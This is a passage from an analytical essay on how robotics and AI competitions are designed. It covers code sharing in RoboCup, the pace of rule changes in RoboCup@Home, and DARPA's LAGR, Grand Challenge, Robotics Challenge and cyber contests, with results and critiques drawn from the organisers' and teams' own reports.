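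Prokopenko and Wang's own team, Gliders, built on agent2d and won the title in 2016, beating HELIOS, which had shared the code, 2–1 in the final after extra time. Four years earlier, UT Austin Villa had also beaten the team whose code it used. Still, the release of agent2d did not quickly open the championship to other teams. Brainstormers, WrightEagle and HELIOS won every title from 2005 to 2015, both before and after the release.

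A later experiment shows how far the shared code takes a team. For Prokopenko and Wang (2018), in *Gliders2d*, the starting point was unmodified agent2d, to which they made six improvements one at a time. After each step they played about 1,000 games against each of three opponents. These are the average scores before and after all six changes:

| Opponent | Unmodified agent2d | After six changes |
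|---|---|---|
| agent2d | 2.29–2.29 | 5.21–1.01 |
| Gliders2013, a 2013 semi-finalist | 0.57–6.05 | 0.78–0.99 |
| HELIOS2018, the 2018 champion | 0.12–12.85 | 0.26–4.60 |

On its own, the shared code lost to the champion HELIOS2018 by an average of almost 13 goals. The first of six changes only made players run at full speed in four more situations, but it cut the average defeat to about 7 goals. All six together brought the team almost level with a semi-finalist from five years before. A newcomer might not do as well, because the people who chose the changes had already won a world title. Some of the changes also depended on the opponent's name, so part of the gain may not carry over to other teams.

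### Does sharing hold a league back?

The first of two main complaints about shared code is that teams stop trying new things. By 2014 the Standard Platform League was converging on B-Human's walking engine, and some people in the league thought many teams were making little or no effort to go beyond established methods. Competition naturally leads to this, because a team that writes its own walk from scratch will probably lose for a year or two to teams that borrowed a good one, even if its own approach would eventually be better.

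Later events give this complaint some support. The next big advance in walking, learned policies, reached many teams through Booster's code, and even B-Human built its new walk on Booster Gym. After more than 15 years of work on walking, the league's teams replaced much of it with methods that a manufacturer had packaged for them. But a few dozen university teams programming an ageing robot may never have been likely to make that advance, whether or not they shared code.

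The second complaint is that sharing has not made the games any closer. According to RoboCup's *Standard Platform League Results 2023* (2023), B-Human beat HTWK Robots 9–0 in the final after winning its quarter-final and semi-final 10–0. RoboCup's *Standard Platform League Results 2024* (2024) shows that B-Human beat the same team 10–0 in the next final and conceded one goal in three knockout games. The league had a mercy rule for one-sided matches, so the real gap may have been larger. On the new robot in 2026, B-Human scored 73 goals and conceded three in eight games, according to RoboCup's *Results 2026* (2026).

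These results came after B-Human had published its complete software, so secrecy can't explain them. The rules did not let a team enter a plain copy, and any release was already months old by the next tournament. Skill and experience probably mattered more. B-Human's program now has about 150,000 lines, and as early as 2013 Röfer and Laue admitted that hardly anyone could know all of it. The team usually has 8 to 30 members, many of whom work on the robots as part of their degree. Rivals who download the code still lack the members' knowledge of why it was written that way.

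Defenders of sharing reply that it raises the standard of weaker teams and moves the competition to problems that nobody has solved. WisTex United, a joint team from Wisconsin and Texas, is probably the best example. Labiosa told the league in *BHumanCode Usage WisTex United* that the team took its vision, localisation, movement and communication from B-Human's 2023 release and replaced only the high-level behaviour. It used reinforcement learning instead of writing rules for when to dribble or shoot. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) describes the system, which uses hand-written rules to choose between several learned skills.

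WisTex United won the league's lower division in 2024, and the Wisconsin group reports third place in the upper division a year later. Labiosa, Cong and Hanna (2026), in *Badger Bots Team Description Paper*, add that several other teams began to explore reinforcement learning with training software the Wisconsin group had released. A small group could hardly have tested learned tactics on real robots if it had first had to write all the underlying software. B-Human's early licence would probably have ruled the entry out because it required teams to replace more than one major part of the code, so looser terms led to more research in this case.

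Borrowing code can also make results easier to interpret. When teams use the same robots, a difference in their results comes from the software, but it isn't clear which part. If the teams also share all their software except the behaviour code, the difference comes mostly from that code. RoboCup's organisers could have run such comparisons every year with standard robots and public code, but they have made little systematic use of them.

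Match results are less informative about the weaker teams. In the upper division's 2024 knockout rounds, all five games without B-Human or HTWK Robots ended with a margin of three goals or fewer, though one such game in 2023 had ended 8–0. The small margins in 2024 could mean that shared code had brought the other teams closer together, or just that those teams didn't score much.

These records can't show how much sharing code helped, because RoboCup never ran a league with the same robots and no sharing. Robots, rules, funding and methods all changed while the code was spreading. B-Human might have dominated by even more if it had kept its code to itself, or a rival forced to start from scratch might have found something better. There is fairly strong evidence that sharing helps newcomers, since several did well with borrowed software, but it is much less clear whether sharing made the best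 teams better.

### Code that nobody reused

Sharing code achieved almost nothing in the Semantic Robot Vision Challenge, a scavenger hunt for robots first held in 2007. The organiser gave each robot a list of objects and a limited time to collect pictures of them from the internet. The robot then searched an unfamiliar room and returned a photograph of each object it found, with a box drawn around it. A separate software league supplied the photographs, so that teams without a robot could take part.

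The contest encouraged or required teams to share their code. Helmer, Meger and colleagues had competed as a team from the University of British Columbia, and after two editions they wrote in *Semantic Robot Vision Challenge* (2009) that code reuse appeared to be "non-existent".

To reuse the software from the robot Curious George, another team would have had to rebuild most of the robot. Curious George had a wheeled base, an onboard computer, four networked laptops, a stereo camera for spotting anything interesting and an ordinary zoom camera for a closer look. Other teams used laser scanners, sonar or a single video camera. Only a few parts of the software, such as the program that assembled training pictures, would have been useful to everyone.

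Helmer and colleagues thought a single standard robot would be the best solution if somebody paid for it. But they noted that the organiser would have to choose one set of sensors for teams that all preferred different ones, and that every team would need access to the robot for practice. DARPA's LAGR programme for off-road driving could afford to give its teams both identical robots and baseline code, but a small academic contest could not. As a cheaper option, they suggested requiring a common open-source framework such as ROS, the Robot Operating System, which lets teams freely combine separate programs that exchange standard messages.

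However, Röfer and Laue found that even other teams using the same robot, the NAO, had trouble using a single B-Human module in their own software, because most modules relied on B-Human's tools for mathematics, data storage and debugging. It was much easier to adopt the whole framework and replace parts of it. B-Human's code also had years to spread, whereas the vision contest had held only two editions.

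Nobody reused code in the contest's software league, and hardware cannot explain that either, because the league had no robots to rebuild. Helmer and colleagues proposed splitting the league's single task into steps, such as collecting and filtering the pictures, recognising the object and locating it in the photograph. A team could then use the best existing programs for two of the steps and work on the third.

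## How fast should a competition get harder?

RoboCup made its soccer leagues harder mostly by removing aids such as beacons and coloured goals. RoboCup@Home, the tournament's league for household robots, had few such aids to remove. Holz, Ruiz del Solar and colleagues (2014) describe its approach as the reverse of soccer's, because it started with very simple tasks in a complex, real environment. Since 2006 its robots have followed people, fetched drinks and taken spoken orders in a furnished apartment that teams first see when they arrive.

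The pace of change is easier to study in household robot competitions than in robot soccer. Household robots earn points out of a fixed maximum, so their scores drop visibly when the organisers ask for too much, whereas a soccer match has a result however hard the rules are.

### From whole tasks to single steps

In the 2006 and 2007 RoboCup@Home competitions, a robot earned points only if it completed the entire task. A robot that took an order, found the right drink and dropped it on the way back scored zero, the same as one that never left the door, so the organisers could learn little from the scores about which abilities were improving. In 2008 they split each test into steps that earned points separately and had to be completed in order. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (Matamoros, Seib and Paulus, 2018) reports that the plan was to raise the difficulty every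 third year and only fine-tune in between, so that teams had time to adapt.

*RoboCup@Home* (Iocchi, Holz and colleagues, 2015) explains how the league used these scores to adjust the rules. The organisers estimated how much each ability contributed to each step of a test. If a step was worth 100 points and depended 70% on navigation and 30% on tracking a person, a robot that completed it earned 70 points for navigation and 30 for tracking. The organisers then divided a team's total points for each ability by the most it could have earned for that ability. If the percentage stayed high for years, they concluded that the problem had become too simple and that teams had found solutions specialised to the test, so they made the test harder.

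In the "Follow me" test, for example, each team in 2007 and 2008 chose the person its robot would follow, and that person wore special markers. In 2009 the robot had to follow a stranger, in 2010 it had to do so outside the apartment, and in 2011 other people cut in between the robot and the person it was following. The best finalist scored 100% for person tracking throughout these changes. In 2012 the organisers added a crowd and a ride in a lift. The best score fell to 62%, and the finalists' average fell from 76% to 33%.

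Across all abilities, the finalists' scores went up and down with the rules:

| Year | Best score in each ability, averaged | Average finalist | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 48.9% | 26.4% | new scoring |
| 2009 | 61.5% | 44.4% | small |
| 2010 | 41.6% | 22.4% | large |
| 2011 | 63.3% | 32.5% | small |
| 2012 | 58.2% | 24.8% | large |
| 2013 | 40.3% | 21.6% | not classified |
| 2014 | 75.2% | 37.8% | small |

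Iocchi and colleagues conclude that performance improves when the rules stay much the same and drops after a large change. A harder test should produce lower scores, so the recoveries are more informative than the drops. They suggest that teams could often catch up within a year. However, the league did not keep strictly to its three-year plan, since the large changes of 2010 and 2012 were only two years apart. Scores also fell sharply in 2013, even though that year is not on the list of large changes.

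### How one failure hid everything after it

By 2013 the league's Technical Committee, which writes the rules, was worried because robots were failing at tasks that people considered more or less solved, and some robots could not even start them.

Part of the reason was the order of the steps. From 2010 a test normally began with the robot waiting for a door to open, entering the apartment and receiving a command. A robot that missed the door opening or misheard the command could go no further, even if it grasped objects very well. Loose USB connectors and noise from the audience made such failures common. If a robot succeeds at each of the first three steps four times out of five, it will reach the fourth only about half the time, and its score for that step will look poor even if it never makes a mistake there.

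This also makes the percentages in the table less reliable as measures of each ability. When a robot failed a step, the organisers knew that at least one of the abilities involved had failed, but not which. A low score for handling objects in 2013 could mean that robots dropped things or that they never reached the kitchen.

In 2014 the organisers added a test of basic skills, and most robots did badly even though the tasks were relatively simple. This seems to conflict with the finalists' scores, which were the best in years, but "most robots" includes many that never reached the final. For 2015 the committee replaced the step-by-step tests in the first stage of the tournament with separate tests of abilities such as navigation, speech recognition and handling objects. Each robot took every ability test three times, and its score was the average of its two best runs, which reduced the role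 of luck.

Testing speech separately helped the committee see that it had misdiagnosed a fault. Robots had seemed not to hear commands, so in 2014 the organisers let teams bypass speech recognition, and in 2015 they required robots to accept commands as printed QR codes. Many robots still did nothing, although they now had the exact words. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019), in *RoboCup@Home*, report that the committee then blamed the programs that interpreted the commands. About a month before the 2016 tournament, it published the software that generated the commands, along with the grammar it used.

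After that fix, people were reading computer-generated sentences to robots whose programmers had seen the grammar, so the league had in effect put back a simplification. *From Commands to Goal-based Dialogs* (Matamoros, Harbusch and Paulus, 2019), co-written by the person in charge of the generator, credits the generator's release with immediate gains but calls its effect on natural language "pernicious".

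### Easy points and ignored tasks

The 2015 rules also let robots get help with a step or skip it, as long as the next step did not depend on it. This solved the problem of early failures. The games became more fun to watch and, according to Matamoros and colleagues, the teams' frustration almost disappeared.

But teams now attempted the easy steps and ignored the new ones, such as pouring a drink, describing an unfamiliar object or avoiding tiny and reflective obstacles. The organisers offered more points for the new steps, which did not help. A team with limited time has good reason to ignore the extra points. If its robot has a 2% chance of completing a 100-point task, the attempt is worth two points on average, and doubling the reward raises that to only four. A 20-point task that the robot completes 80% of the time is worth 16.

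Team NimbRo's robot had poured pancake mix into a pan in the 2011 final. But finals and open demonstrations let a team choose its task and make last-minute adjustments, which referees thought were often decisive. A robot that can pour once in a demonstration may be far from pouring reliably in a test.

### Was 2016 a recovery?

Matamoros and colleagues report that performance rose immediately in 2016, because the ability tests had shown teams their weaknesses. The published scores for individual tests are less encouraging. These are averages for the five best teams in the open league, where teams may use any robot, calculated from the scores in Matamoros and colleagues' paper and, for speech in 2017, also from the paper on spoken commands:

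| Type of test | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 17% | 29% | unclear |
| Handling objects | 23% | 12% | 4% |
| Speech | 75% | 73% | 59% or 78% |

Only navigation improved in 2016. The comparison is rough because the tests and their maximum scores also changed, but there is little sign of a general recovery in these three areas.

The 2017 figures are also uncertain. The two speech averages appear to come from the same points, which one paper divided by 200 and the other by 150. Speech either improved or got clearly worse, depending on which maximum is correct. The published navigation scores are identical to the speech scores, which is probably a copying mistake.

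### What went wrong in 2017

The 2016 competition encouraged the committee to make the tasks harder again. Matamoros and colleagues called the results that followed the lowest in the league's history. A year later, in *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home*, Matamoros, Seib and Paulus (2019) softened this to "one of the lowest".

The league had also split in three that year, adding one league for teams using Toyota's HSR robot and another for teams using SoftBank's Pepper alongside the open league. Several experienced teams moved to the new leagues, and new teams took their places in the open one. Scores could have fallen because the tasks were harder, because many teams had an unfamiliar robot, or because the open league had lost some of its best teams.

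The unfamiliar robots probably explain part of the decline. In the speech tests, the five best teams averaged 33% in the Toyota league and 44% in the Pepper league, well below the open league on either calculation. Those robots had limited computing power, and their built-in speech recognition was worse than other software. Any average across the three leagues would have dropped even if the tasks had not changed.

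Handling objects is different, because scores collapsed within the open league, where teams could keep their old robots. They had already halved in 2016, before the split. In 2017, almost no team tried to move anything in a test of putting away groceries. In a table-setting test, all the teams chose the objects that were easiest to grasp and didn't attempt the cutlery. The organisers modified several tests for 2018, and several teams then handled cutlery remarkably well. Teams therefore seem to have mostly been avoiding the harder objects, though some may have needed the extra year to prepare.

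The departure of experienced teams could still have made this worse. Separating the causes properly would require comparing the same teams on the same test in both years, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Announcing changes years ahead

Teams often panicked and complained when they heard about the next year's changes. Matamoros and colleagues warn that teams lose interest if a competition gets harder too quickly, but research may stagnate if the pace is too slow. They propose a long-term roadmap, detailed for the next few years and vaguer after that, which organisers would adjust according to how teams perform.

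A roadmap might also give the organisers continuity. RoboCup@Home elects its Technical Committee every year, and a committee of mostly new members sometimes overturns its predecessor's plans. Some teams have said they would have used their resources better if they had known where the league was heading.

RoboCup's wheeled Middle Size League published its *Roadmap for Rules and Regulations* on 29 June 2025. The roadmap limits each year's changes to an amount of work that all teams can reasonably manage. Under the roadmap, compulsory hardware changes should fit in with normal upgrades and maintenance.

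The plan for the ball shows how gradual a change can be. The league normally plays with a yellow ball. It had offered balls of other colours as a side challenge several times, but gave up because no team succeeded. It then decided that machine learning had made the task feasible, and set out these steps:

- In 2025, teams can test their robots with various balls, but nobody has to use them in a match.
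- In 2026, the organisers draw one of five balls 10 to 20 minutes before each match. Teams have photographs in advance, and each may veto one ball.
- In 2028, teams first see the balls at the tournament. The referee picks one just before kick-off, too late for anyone to change the software.

Matches against people follow a similar pattern. In 2026 every team has to play one, but the score doesn't count. From 2027 these matches make up half of each team's first round and affect its ranking. A team that cannot play safely is penalised, so teams cannot ignore the task the way RoboCup@Home teams ignored pouring.

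According to RoboCup MSL's *2025 Rule Changes* (2025), the committee in office at the time decides the exact rule and the year it takes effect. This lets the league postpone a step if teams are not ready, but teams cannot fully rely on the dates. A larger problem is the reorganisation that RoboCup's board announced three weeks after the roadmap appeared, because the final step for the ball is due a year after the wheeled leagues' last international tournament.

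Matamoros and colleagues suggest that RoboCup@Home try each new speech difficulty on recordings first. Every team would receive the same recorded requests from people with no robotics background, and the results would count for a small part of the total score. One or two years later, the organisers would add the difficulty to one live test, and then to the others. This would let them find out whether a step was too big before it could spoil a tournament.

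### Changing the rules during a contest

The first AI Driving Olympics, held in 2018, lasted weeks rather than years. Entrants wrote programs to drive small robot cars around a model town. The first entries arrived in October, and the final took place on 9 December. In *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018*, the organisers, Zilly, Tani and colleagues (2019), admit that they changed the scoring rules too often and too close to the end. They think this may have made it harder for people to take part and improve steadily. They planned to settle the rules early for the next edition.

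That advice is sensible, but it would not have been enough here. The organisers were changing the rules partly because they were still learning how to score the task. At one point a car could earn a high score by spinning in circles, and if they had fixed the rules in October, they might have been stuck with that mistake. A trial round whose scores don't count would let organisers find such problems before they commit to fixed rules.

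The steps in difficulty were also too large. Most of the roughly 2,000 entries were for the easiest of the three tasks, following a lane on an empty road, so the organisers dropped the other two from the final. The finalists had qualified in a simulator and had little opportunity to practise on the real cars. The winner's best run covered 12 tiles of road, and the other 24 runs in the final all ended within three tiles.

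### Choosing a pace

Two or three years between large changes seems reasonable for a yearly robot contest, but there is little evidence for that interval. The interval reflects how long university teams need to rebuild robots and train new students, so it may be far too long for a software-only contest.

Scoring abilities separately as well as together has better support, since that is how RoboCup@Home traced its speech problem. To learn from the scores, organisers should also avoid changing the difficulty and the mix of entrants in the same year. Important new tasks probably have to be compulsory, because extra points alone did not persuade entrants to attempt them. Announcing changes early also seems wise, although the evidence is mainly that teams asked for it.

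All of this is based on a few contests, described mostly by their organisers and competitors. RoboCup@Home had only about five finalists a year, and nobody ran a second version that got harder at a different speed. The robots also changed for reasons unrelated to the rules. Two of the league's teams used the shared robot software ROS in 2010, and by 2014 about 80% of teams did. Affordable depth cameras, which helped robots separate an object from the table under it, arrived in the same period.

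## How did US defence contests move from test courses to real conditions?

RoboCup's committees can ask only for what university teams can afford. DARPA, the US military's research agency, can pay teams, buy them robots and employ its own staff to run the tests. It has used this freedom to raise difficulty in different ways. In the LAGR programme, it changed the test course every month. The Grand Challenges started with something close to the full task. The Robotics Challenge began in a simulator and ended on a mock disaster site, and DARPA's cyber contests moved from an artificial operating system to real software.

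### LAGR and its monthly tests

LAGR (Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles) ran from 2004 to 2008 and was meant to speed up research on robots that drive themselves across rough country. In *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation*, Jackel, Hackett and colleagues (2007) cite a National Academies report that found off-road speed in complex terrain had only doubled in a decade. Most robots mapped the ground near them with lasers or stereo cameras, then used hand-written rules to decide where they could drive. They repeated mistakes, and they drove into dead ends because they couldn't see far ahead. DARPA hoped machine learning would help, for instance in telling a rock from a bush that a robot can push through.

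In earlier DARPA programmes, each team had built or adapted its own robot, which took time away from research and made results extremely hard to compare. In LAGR, as in RoboCup's Standard Platform League, every team used the same model of robot. Carnegie Mellon University built the robots, and DARPA gave two to each of eight teams. Each robot weighed 100 kilograms and carried two pairs of stereo cameras, a GPS receiver and a bumper that detected collisions.

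The robots also came with working navigation software, called the baseline code, which had been state of the art in 2004. It had separate modules for stereo vision, obstacle detection and path planning, so a team could replace just one and see whether the robot drove better.

After three months of practice, the teams began sending their code to DARPA for monthly tests. A government crew ran it on government robots, on courses about 100 metres long. Teams watched by live video, and afterwards DARPA gave every team complete logs of the runs. Nobody had to ship a robot or travel, so DARPA could test often and adjust each new course to how the robots had just performed. Teams could skip a month but seldom did, and some found the rapid cycle distracted them from longer-term work.

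Since the course kept changing, a fast run could mean a better program or just an easier course. DARPA therefore also ran the baseline code on each course and divided each team's speed by the baseline's. If the baseline averaged 0.5 metres per second and a team averaged 0.8, the team's result was 1.6. In *The DARPA LAGR program* (2006), Jackel, Krotkov and colleagues explain that they used this relative measure because they had no absolute measure of off-road driving.

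### Were the courses really unseen?

DARPA changed the courses so that teams could not memorise them. But about 70% of the tests took place at various spots on Fort Belvoir, an army base in Virginia, so the type of terrain was often familiar, especially since every team had the logs from earlier runs. A program that had learned what Virginia undergrowth looks like might do well there and badly in a desert. The remaining tests, in New Hampshire and Texas, gave some protection against this.

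Other DARPA programmes had the same problem indoors. In Learning Locomotion, a companion to LAGR, a small four-legged robot walked over manufactured boards that imitated rough ground. DARPA tried to use a new board for each test and gave it to the teams only afterwards. New boards were expensive, so it sometimes tilted an old one or sent the robot across it in a different direction. An external camera system also made the task much simpler by giving the robot almost perfect knowledge of its position and the ground, so teams could work on walking without solving vision first.

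*Threading the Needle* (2025) describes a later programme for small drones that fly without GPS. For the first experiment, in 2016, the organisers used scaffolding, tarpaulins and cardboard boxes to build a mock warehouse in a hangar. They moved the obstacles and the starting positions between trials to prevent overfitting. Three further experiments added natural terrain, then buildings and changes in light, and finally flights between indoors and outdoors.

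### A pass mark that everyone could reach

LAGR had two phases of 18 months each. To enter the second phase, a team's code had to drive at least 10% faster than the baseline on two of the last three tests in the first phase. Jackel and colleagues describe this as a "rather modest metric". DARPA chose it so that teams could try risky methods that might not be fully working by the end of the first phase.

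Any team that met a fixed pass mark could advance, so all eight might go through, or none. In many programmes DARPA keeps only the best few teams, so a team that helps a rival may lose its own contract. A fixed pass mark removes that risk, and Jackel and colleagues write that this made teams more willing to share methods and even code.

All eight teams passed, with speeds between 1.2 and 2.2 times the baseline's. Although the pass mark eliminated nobody, it may have reassured teams that they had room to experiment. DARPA set a goal of three times the baseline's speed for the second phase, and average speeds had roughly tripled by the end of the programme.

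Midway through LAGR, Jackel and colleagues estimated that the programme had cut the time needed to double performance from ten years to less than three. Jackel created both programmes, so he was judging his own work. The comparison is also rough, because the earlier figure came from different vehicles on different ground. Machine learning was also new to most of this work, and it might have produced much of the gain even without the monthly tests or a generous pass mark.

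The best record of what teams shared comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that took part in the first phase outside the competition. According to NIST's *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)*, DARPA suggested in the second phase that all teams give their best algorithms to NIST for NIST to combine in one "best-of" controller. NIST first had to write a common interface so that modules from different teams would work together. The programme had 27 tests, and NIST entered versions of the controller in eight of the last nine.

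Sharing code took a request from DARPA and a separate team to integrate it, even though all the teams had the same robot and had started from the same modular software. The pass mark removed a reason for secrecy but seems to have given teams little reason to do the extra work. NIST's summary gives no scores for the combined controller, so it is unclear whether it drove better than the best single team's controller.

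### The Grand Challenges

Stanford's team left LAGR after the first phase to concentrate on DARPA's races for driverless vehicles. DARPA had started the races to reach people beyond its usual contractors, and offered the winner a cash prize. Apart from qualification tests, it held no easier race first.

Fifteen vehicles set off on 13 March 2004 on a 142-mile desert course from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. The first to finish within ten hours would win $1 million. According to DARPA (2014), the best vehicle travelled 7.5 miles, about 5% of the course, and nobody won the prize.

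The day after the race, DARPA announced another for the autumn of 2005, and it later doubled the prize. The new course was also in the desert and ran 132 miles. This time 195 teams entered and five vehicles finished. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Because the task had hardly changed, the improvement is easy to interpret, unlike the rising and falling scores in RoboCup@Home.

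DARPA still simplified the race by giving the vehicles a route with few obstacles, marked by points accurate to within a few metres. Jackel and colleagues observed that robots could drive more than 100 kilometres under such conditions but did poorly off-road when the points were far apart. LAGR was meant to address this problem.

In 2007 DARPA held the Urban Challenge, which moved the race to a staged city in Victorville, California, and added moving traffic. Vehicles had to merge, pass, park and handle intersections, and the organisers scored them on time and on how well they followed California's driving rules. Six of 11 vehicles finished. Boss, from Carnegie Mellon's team Tartan Racing, took just over four hours and won the $2 million prize.

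DARPA's longer-term aim was to develop vehicles that could replace people in dangerous military work such as supply convoys. In January 2026 it announced, in *RACER's finish line* (2026), that the promise of the Grand Challenge "is being fulfilled 20 years later". The RACER programme began in 2021 to develop off-road driving software. The software can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors and needs neither GPS nor a map prepared in advance.

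RACER was organised more like LAGR than like a race. DARPA supplied the teams with all-terrain vehicles that already carried sensors and computers (DARPA, 2022). Field tests took place every six months (DARPA, 2024), with eight in all. In October 2025, army engineers paired a RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched charge that clears a path through a minefield. A month later, soldiers used other RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise against another force.

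These are much closer to real conditions than a desert race. But the claim comes from DARPA, which funded the work, in an article that also advertises RACER to private investors and gives no figures on how often the vehicles failed or needed help. It is also hard to know how much the races contributed, and DARPA acknowledged in 2014 that their effect on driverless vehicles was not easy to quantify. If the claim is right, about 20 years passed between driverless vehicles finishing a desert course and soldiers being able to use them in an exercise.

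### A disaster course in three steps

The Robotics Challenge was DARPA's response to the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, where robots could do little in places too dangerous for people. The robots in this contest had human operators, who worked out of sight of the course and saw only what the robots' sensors sent them. DARPA planned three events from the start:

| | June 2013 | December 2013 | June 2015 |
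|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | simulator | speedway in Florida | outdoor course in California |
| Tasks | three | eight, attempted separately | eight, in one circuit |
| Support | not applicable | power cords and fall protection | none |
| Total time | 15 timed runs | about four hours | about one hour |

The simulator let people who were good at software but had no robot compete. Robohub's *DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge results* (2013) reports that 26 teams from eight countries qualified. Their simulated robots had to drive a vehicle, walk over mud and rubble, and connect a hose and turn a valve. Every exchange with the robot had a half-second delay, and teams could send and receive between 60 and 900 megabits of data, depending on the run.

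DARPA had promised the six best teams the use of an Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory came fifth, but it already had a DARPA-funded robot and gave up most of what it had won, which DARPA divided between two lower-ranked teams. Hong Kong University donated another Atlas to one of them, so seven teams went on to the next event with an Atlas.

At the Trials in December 2013, 16 teams attempted tasks such as climbing a ladder and cutting through a wall. Gill Pratt, who ran the programme, had said he would be thrilled if a single team scored half of the 32 points. Four teams did, and the Japanese team SCHAFT scored 27. DARPA then announced a much harder final. Robots would have no cords or safety lines, and one that fell would have to get up by itself. The connection to the operator would be worse and sometimes drop out.

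The bad connection imitated conditions in a disaster zone and also discouraged teams from steering every movement by remote control. An operator with a good connection can place each of the robot's feet, but if the connection keeps failing, it is better to send a command such as "open the door" and let the robot work out the movements. RoboCup's Humanoid League had discouraged remote control by counting goals scored that way as half. DARPA got a similar effect without a special scoring rule, by using a condition that robots would probably face in real use.

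*Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015) reports that three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. Team KAIST, from South Korea, was the fastest of them at 44 minutes and 28 seconds and won $2 million. Four teams scored nothing. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that ten teams scored more than half of the available points, compared with three at the Trials, even though the final was much harder. The two counts are not quite comparable, because a task was worth up to four points at the Trials and one in the final, and some of the tasks and teams had changed.

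Earlier rankings only partly predicted the results of the final. IHMC Robotics, from Florida, won in the simulator and came second at both the Trials and the final. But KAIST, which won the final, had scored only eight points at the Trials, one too few for DARPA's original list of eight finalists. It joined the list when SCHAFT, which Google had bought, stopped taking DARPA's money. KAIST could otherwise have entered by qualifying again, but a contest limited to the original eight would have excluded it.

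DARPA had never planned to continue the contest after 2015. It removed many simplifications in two years, but the final still used a prepared course, and teams knew all but one of the tasks in advance. With no later edition, DARPA could not remove the remaining simplifications.

### Hacking an operating system that nobody uses

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, DARPA wanted computer systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help. It ran the contest on DECREE, an operating system it had built for small test programs and described as "incompatible with any other software in the world". Programs use system calls to get services from an operating system, such as reading data. DECREE had seven system calls, compared with several hundred in Linux.

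This was an extreme simplification, but it had advantages. Attacks developed for the contest would not run on real computers. Teams could work on analysing programs without first dealing with all the complications of a modern operating system. DARPA wrote new software for the contest, so no entrant could have studied its flaws beforehand.

The drawback of DARPA's simplification was that most existing analysis tools did not work on the test programs, as *cb-multios* notes. That project adapted the programs to ordinary operating systems, which was necessary before they could be widely useful. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) argued that the collection of test programs might be the contest's most useful contribution, because people could use it to compare tools.

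More than 100 teams registered for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Their systems had to repair programs without breaking them or slowing them down too much. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won first place and $2 million (DARPA, 2016). It then played against 14 of the world's best human teams at the hacking conference DEF CON and came last, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, says that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. As chief executive of ForAllSecure, Brumley has an interest in the result, but the final scores do show that the last few places were close.

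### Real software, planted flaws

DARPA's next cyber contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that it used real open-source software, of the kind used in healthcare and energy systems, instead of the earlier contest's "contrived computer architecture". Entrants could now use large language models, with credits donated by AI companies.

The contest had a semifinal in August 2024 and a final a year later. These are the combined results of all teams, so a flaw counts if at least one system found it:

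| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 42 | 7 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which corrected an earlier count of 70 planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which the systems had repaired. These are probably the contest's most convincing results, because nobody had planted those flaws.

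The large improvement between the two events has several possible causes. AI models got better that year, and DARPA gave the finalists more money and freedom. The organisers had also corrected mistakes in the contest's design. In the semifinal, a system could score for a repair only if it had found the flaw itself, which penalised systems that were good at repairing but not at finding. In the final, the organisers tested repairs using evidence from all the teams. They also held three practice rounds that did not count, on a separate set of problems, so that they and the teams could fix faults in their systems.

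Some artificial conditions remained. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, often modelling them on old ones, because a language model might have seen real, published flaws during its training. They also supplied small test programs, called harnesses, that feed data into the software being tested. They did not score the five projects that had no harness.

### What realistic conditions measured

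In the final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Team Atlanta won $4 million with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Trail of Bits and the third-placed team, Theori, were competitive early on, but their systems nearly stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The last-placed system stopped working after its central computer ran out of memory.

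Zhang and colleagues ran a few standard tools on the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. A single tool could find 34 of them, and a single tool could repair about half. They concluded that a system that applied such tools reliably throughout the final would have placed in the top three. Several of them were on the winning team, so they had some interest in presenting reliability as an achievement, but they also had the contest's logs and the other teams' code.

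Reliability matters to anyone who wants to use such a system, so the contest was right to reward it. But the ranking is weak evidence of which team had the best method for finding flaws, much as a robot that failed early in RoboCup@Home had no chance to show what it could do in the rest of the task. The logs were often not detailed enough to separate the quality of a team's method from the reliability of its system. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers record more of what each system does and enter a baseline system of their own for comparison. LAGR had used a baseline this way 20 years earlier.

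General-purpose AI models have also become much better at finding and fixing flaws since the final, so Zhang and colleagues expect the next generation of systems to be simpler. Some of the engineering that decided the 2025 ranking may soon matter less.

### A pass mark or a prize?

LAGR's pass mark let DARPA keep eight approaches going. When an organiser instead limits the number of places, one mistake can eliminate a capable team. In the 2015 qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, Trail of Bits' system found flaws in 65 of 131 programs and rewrote 94 to remove bugs. According to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), a "fatal flaw" dropped it to ninth place, and only seven teams advanced. Ten years later, the same company came second in the AI Cyber Challenge.

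But DARPA needed working baseline code to set a sensible pass mark, and it had to choose and equip its eight teams before anyone knew which would do well. A prize, by contrast, can be open to people the organiser has never heard of. For example, a two-person team from the University of Idaho reached the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge. The organiser also keeps the prize money if everybody fails, as in 2004, although the teams still bear their own costs.

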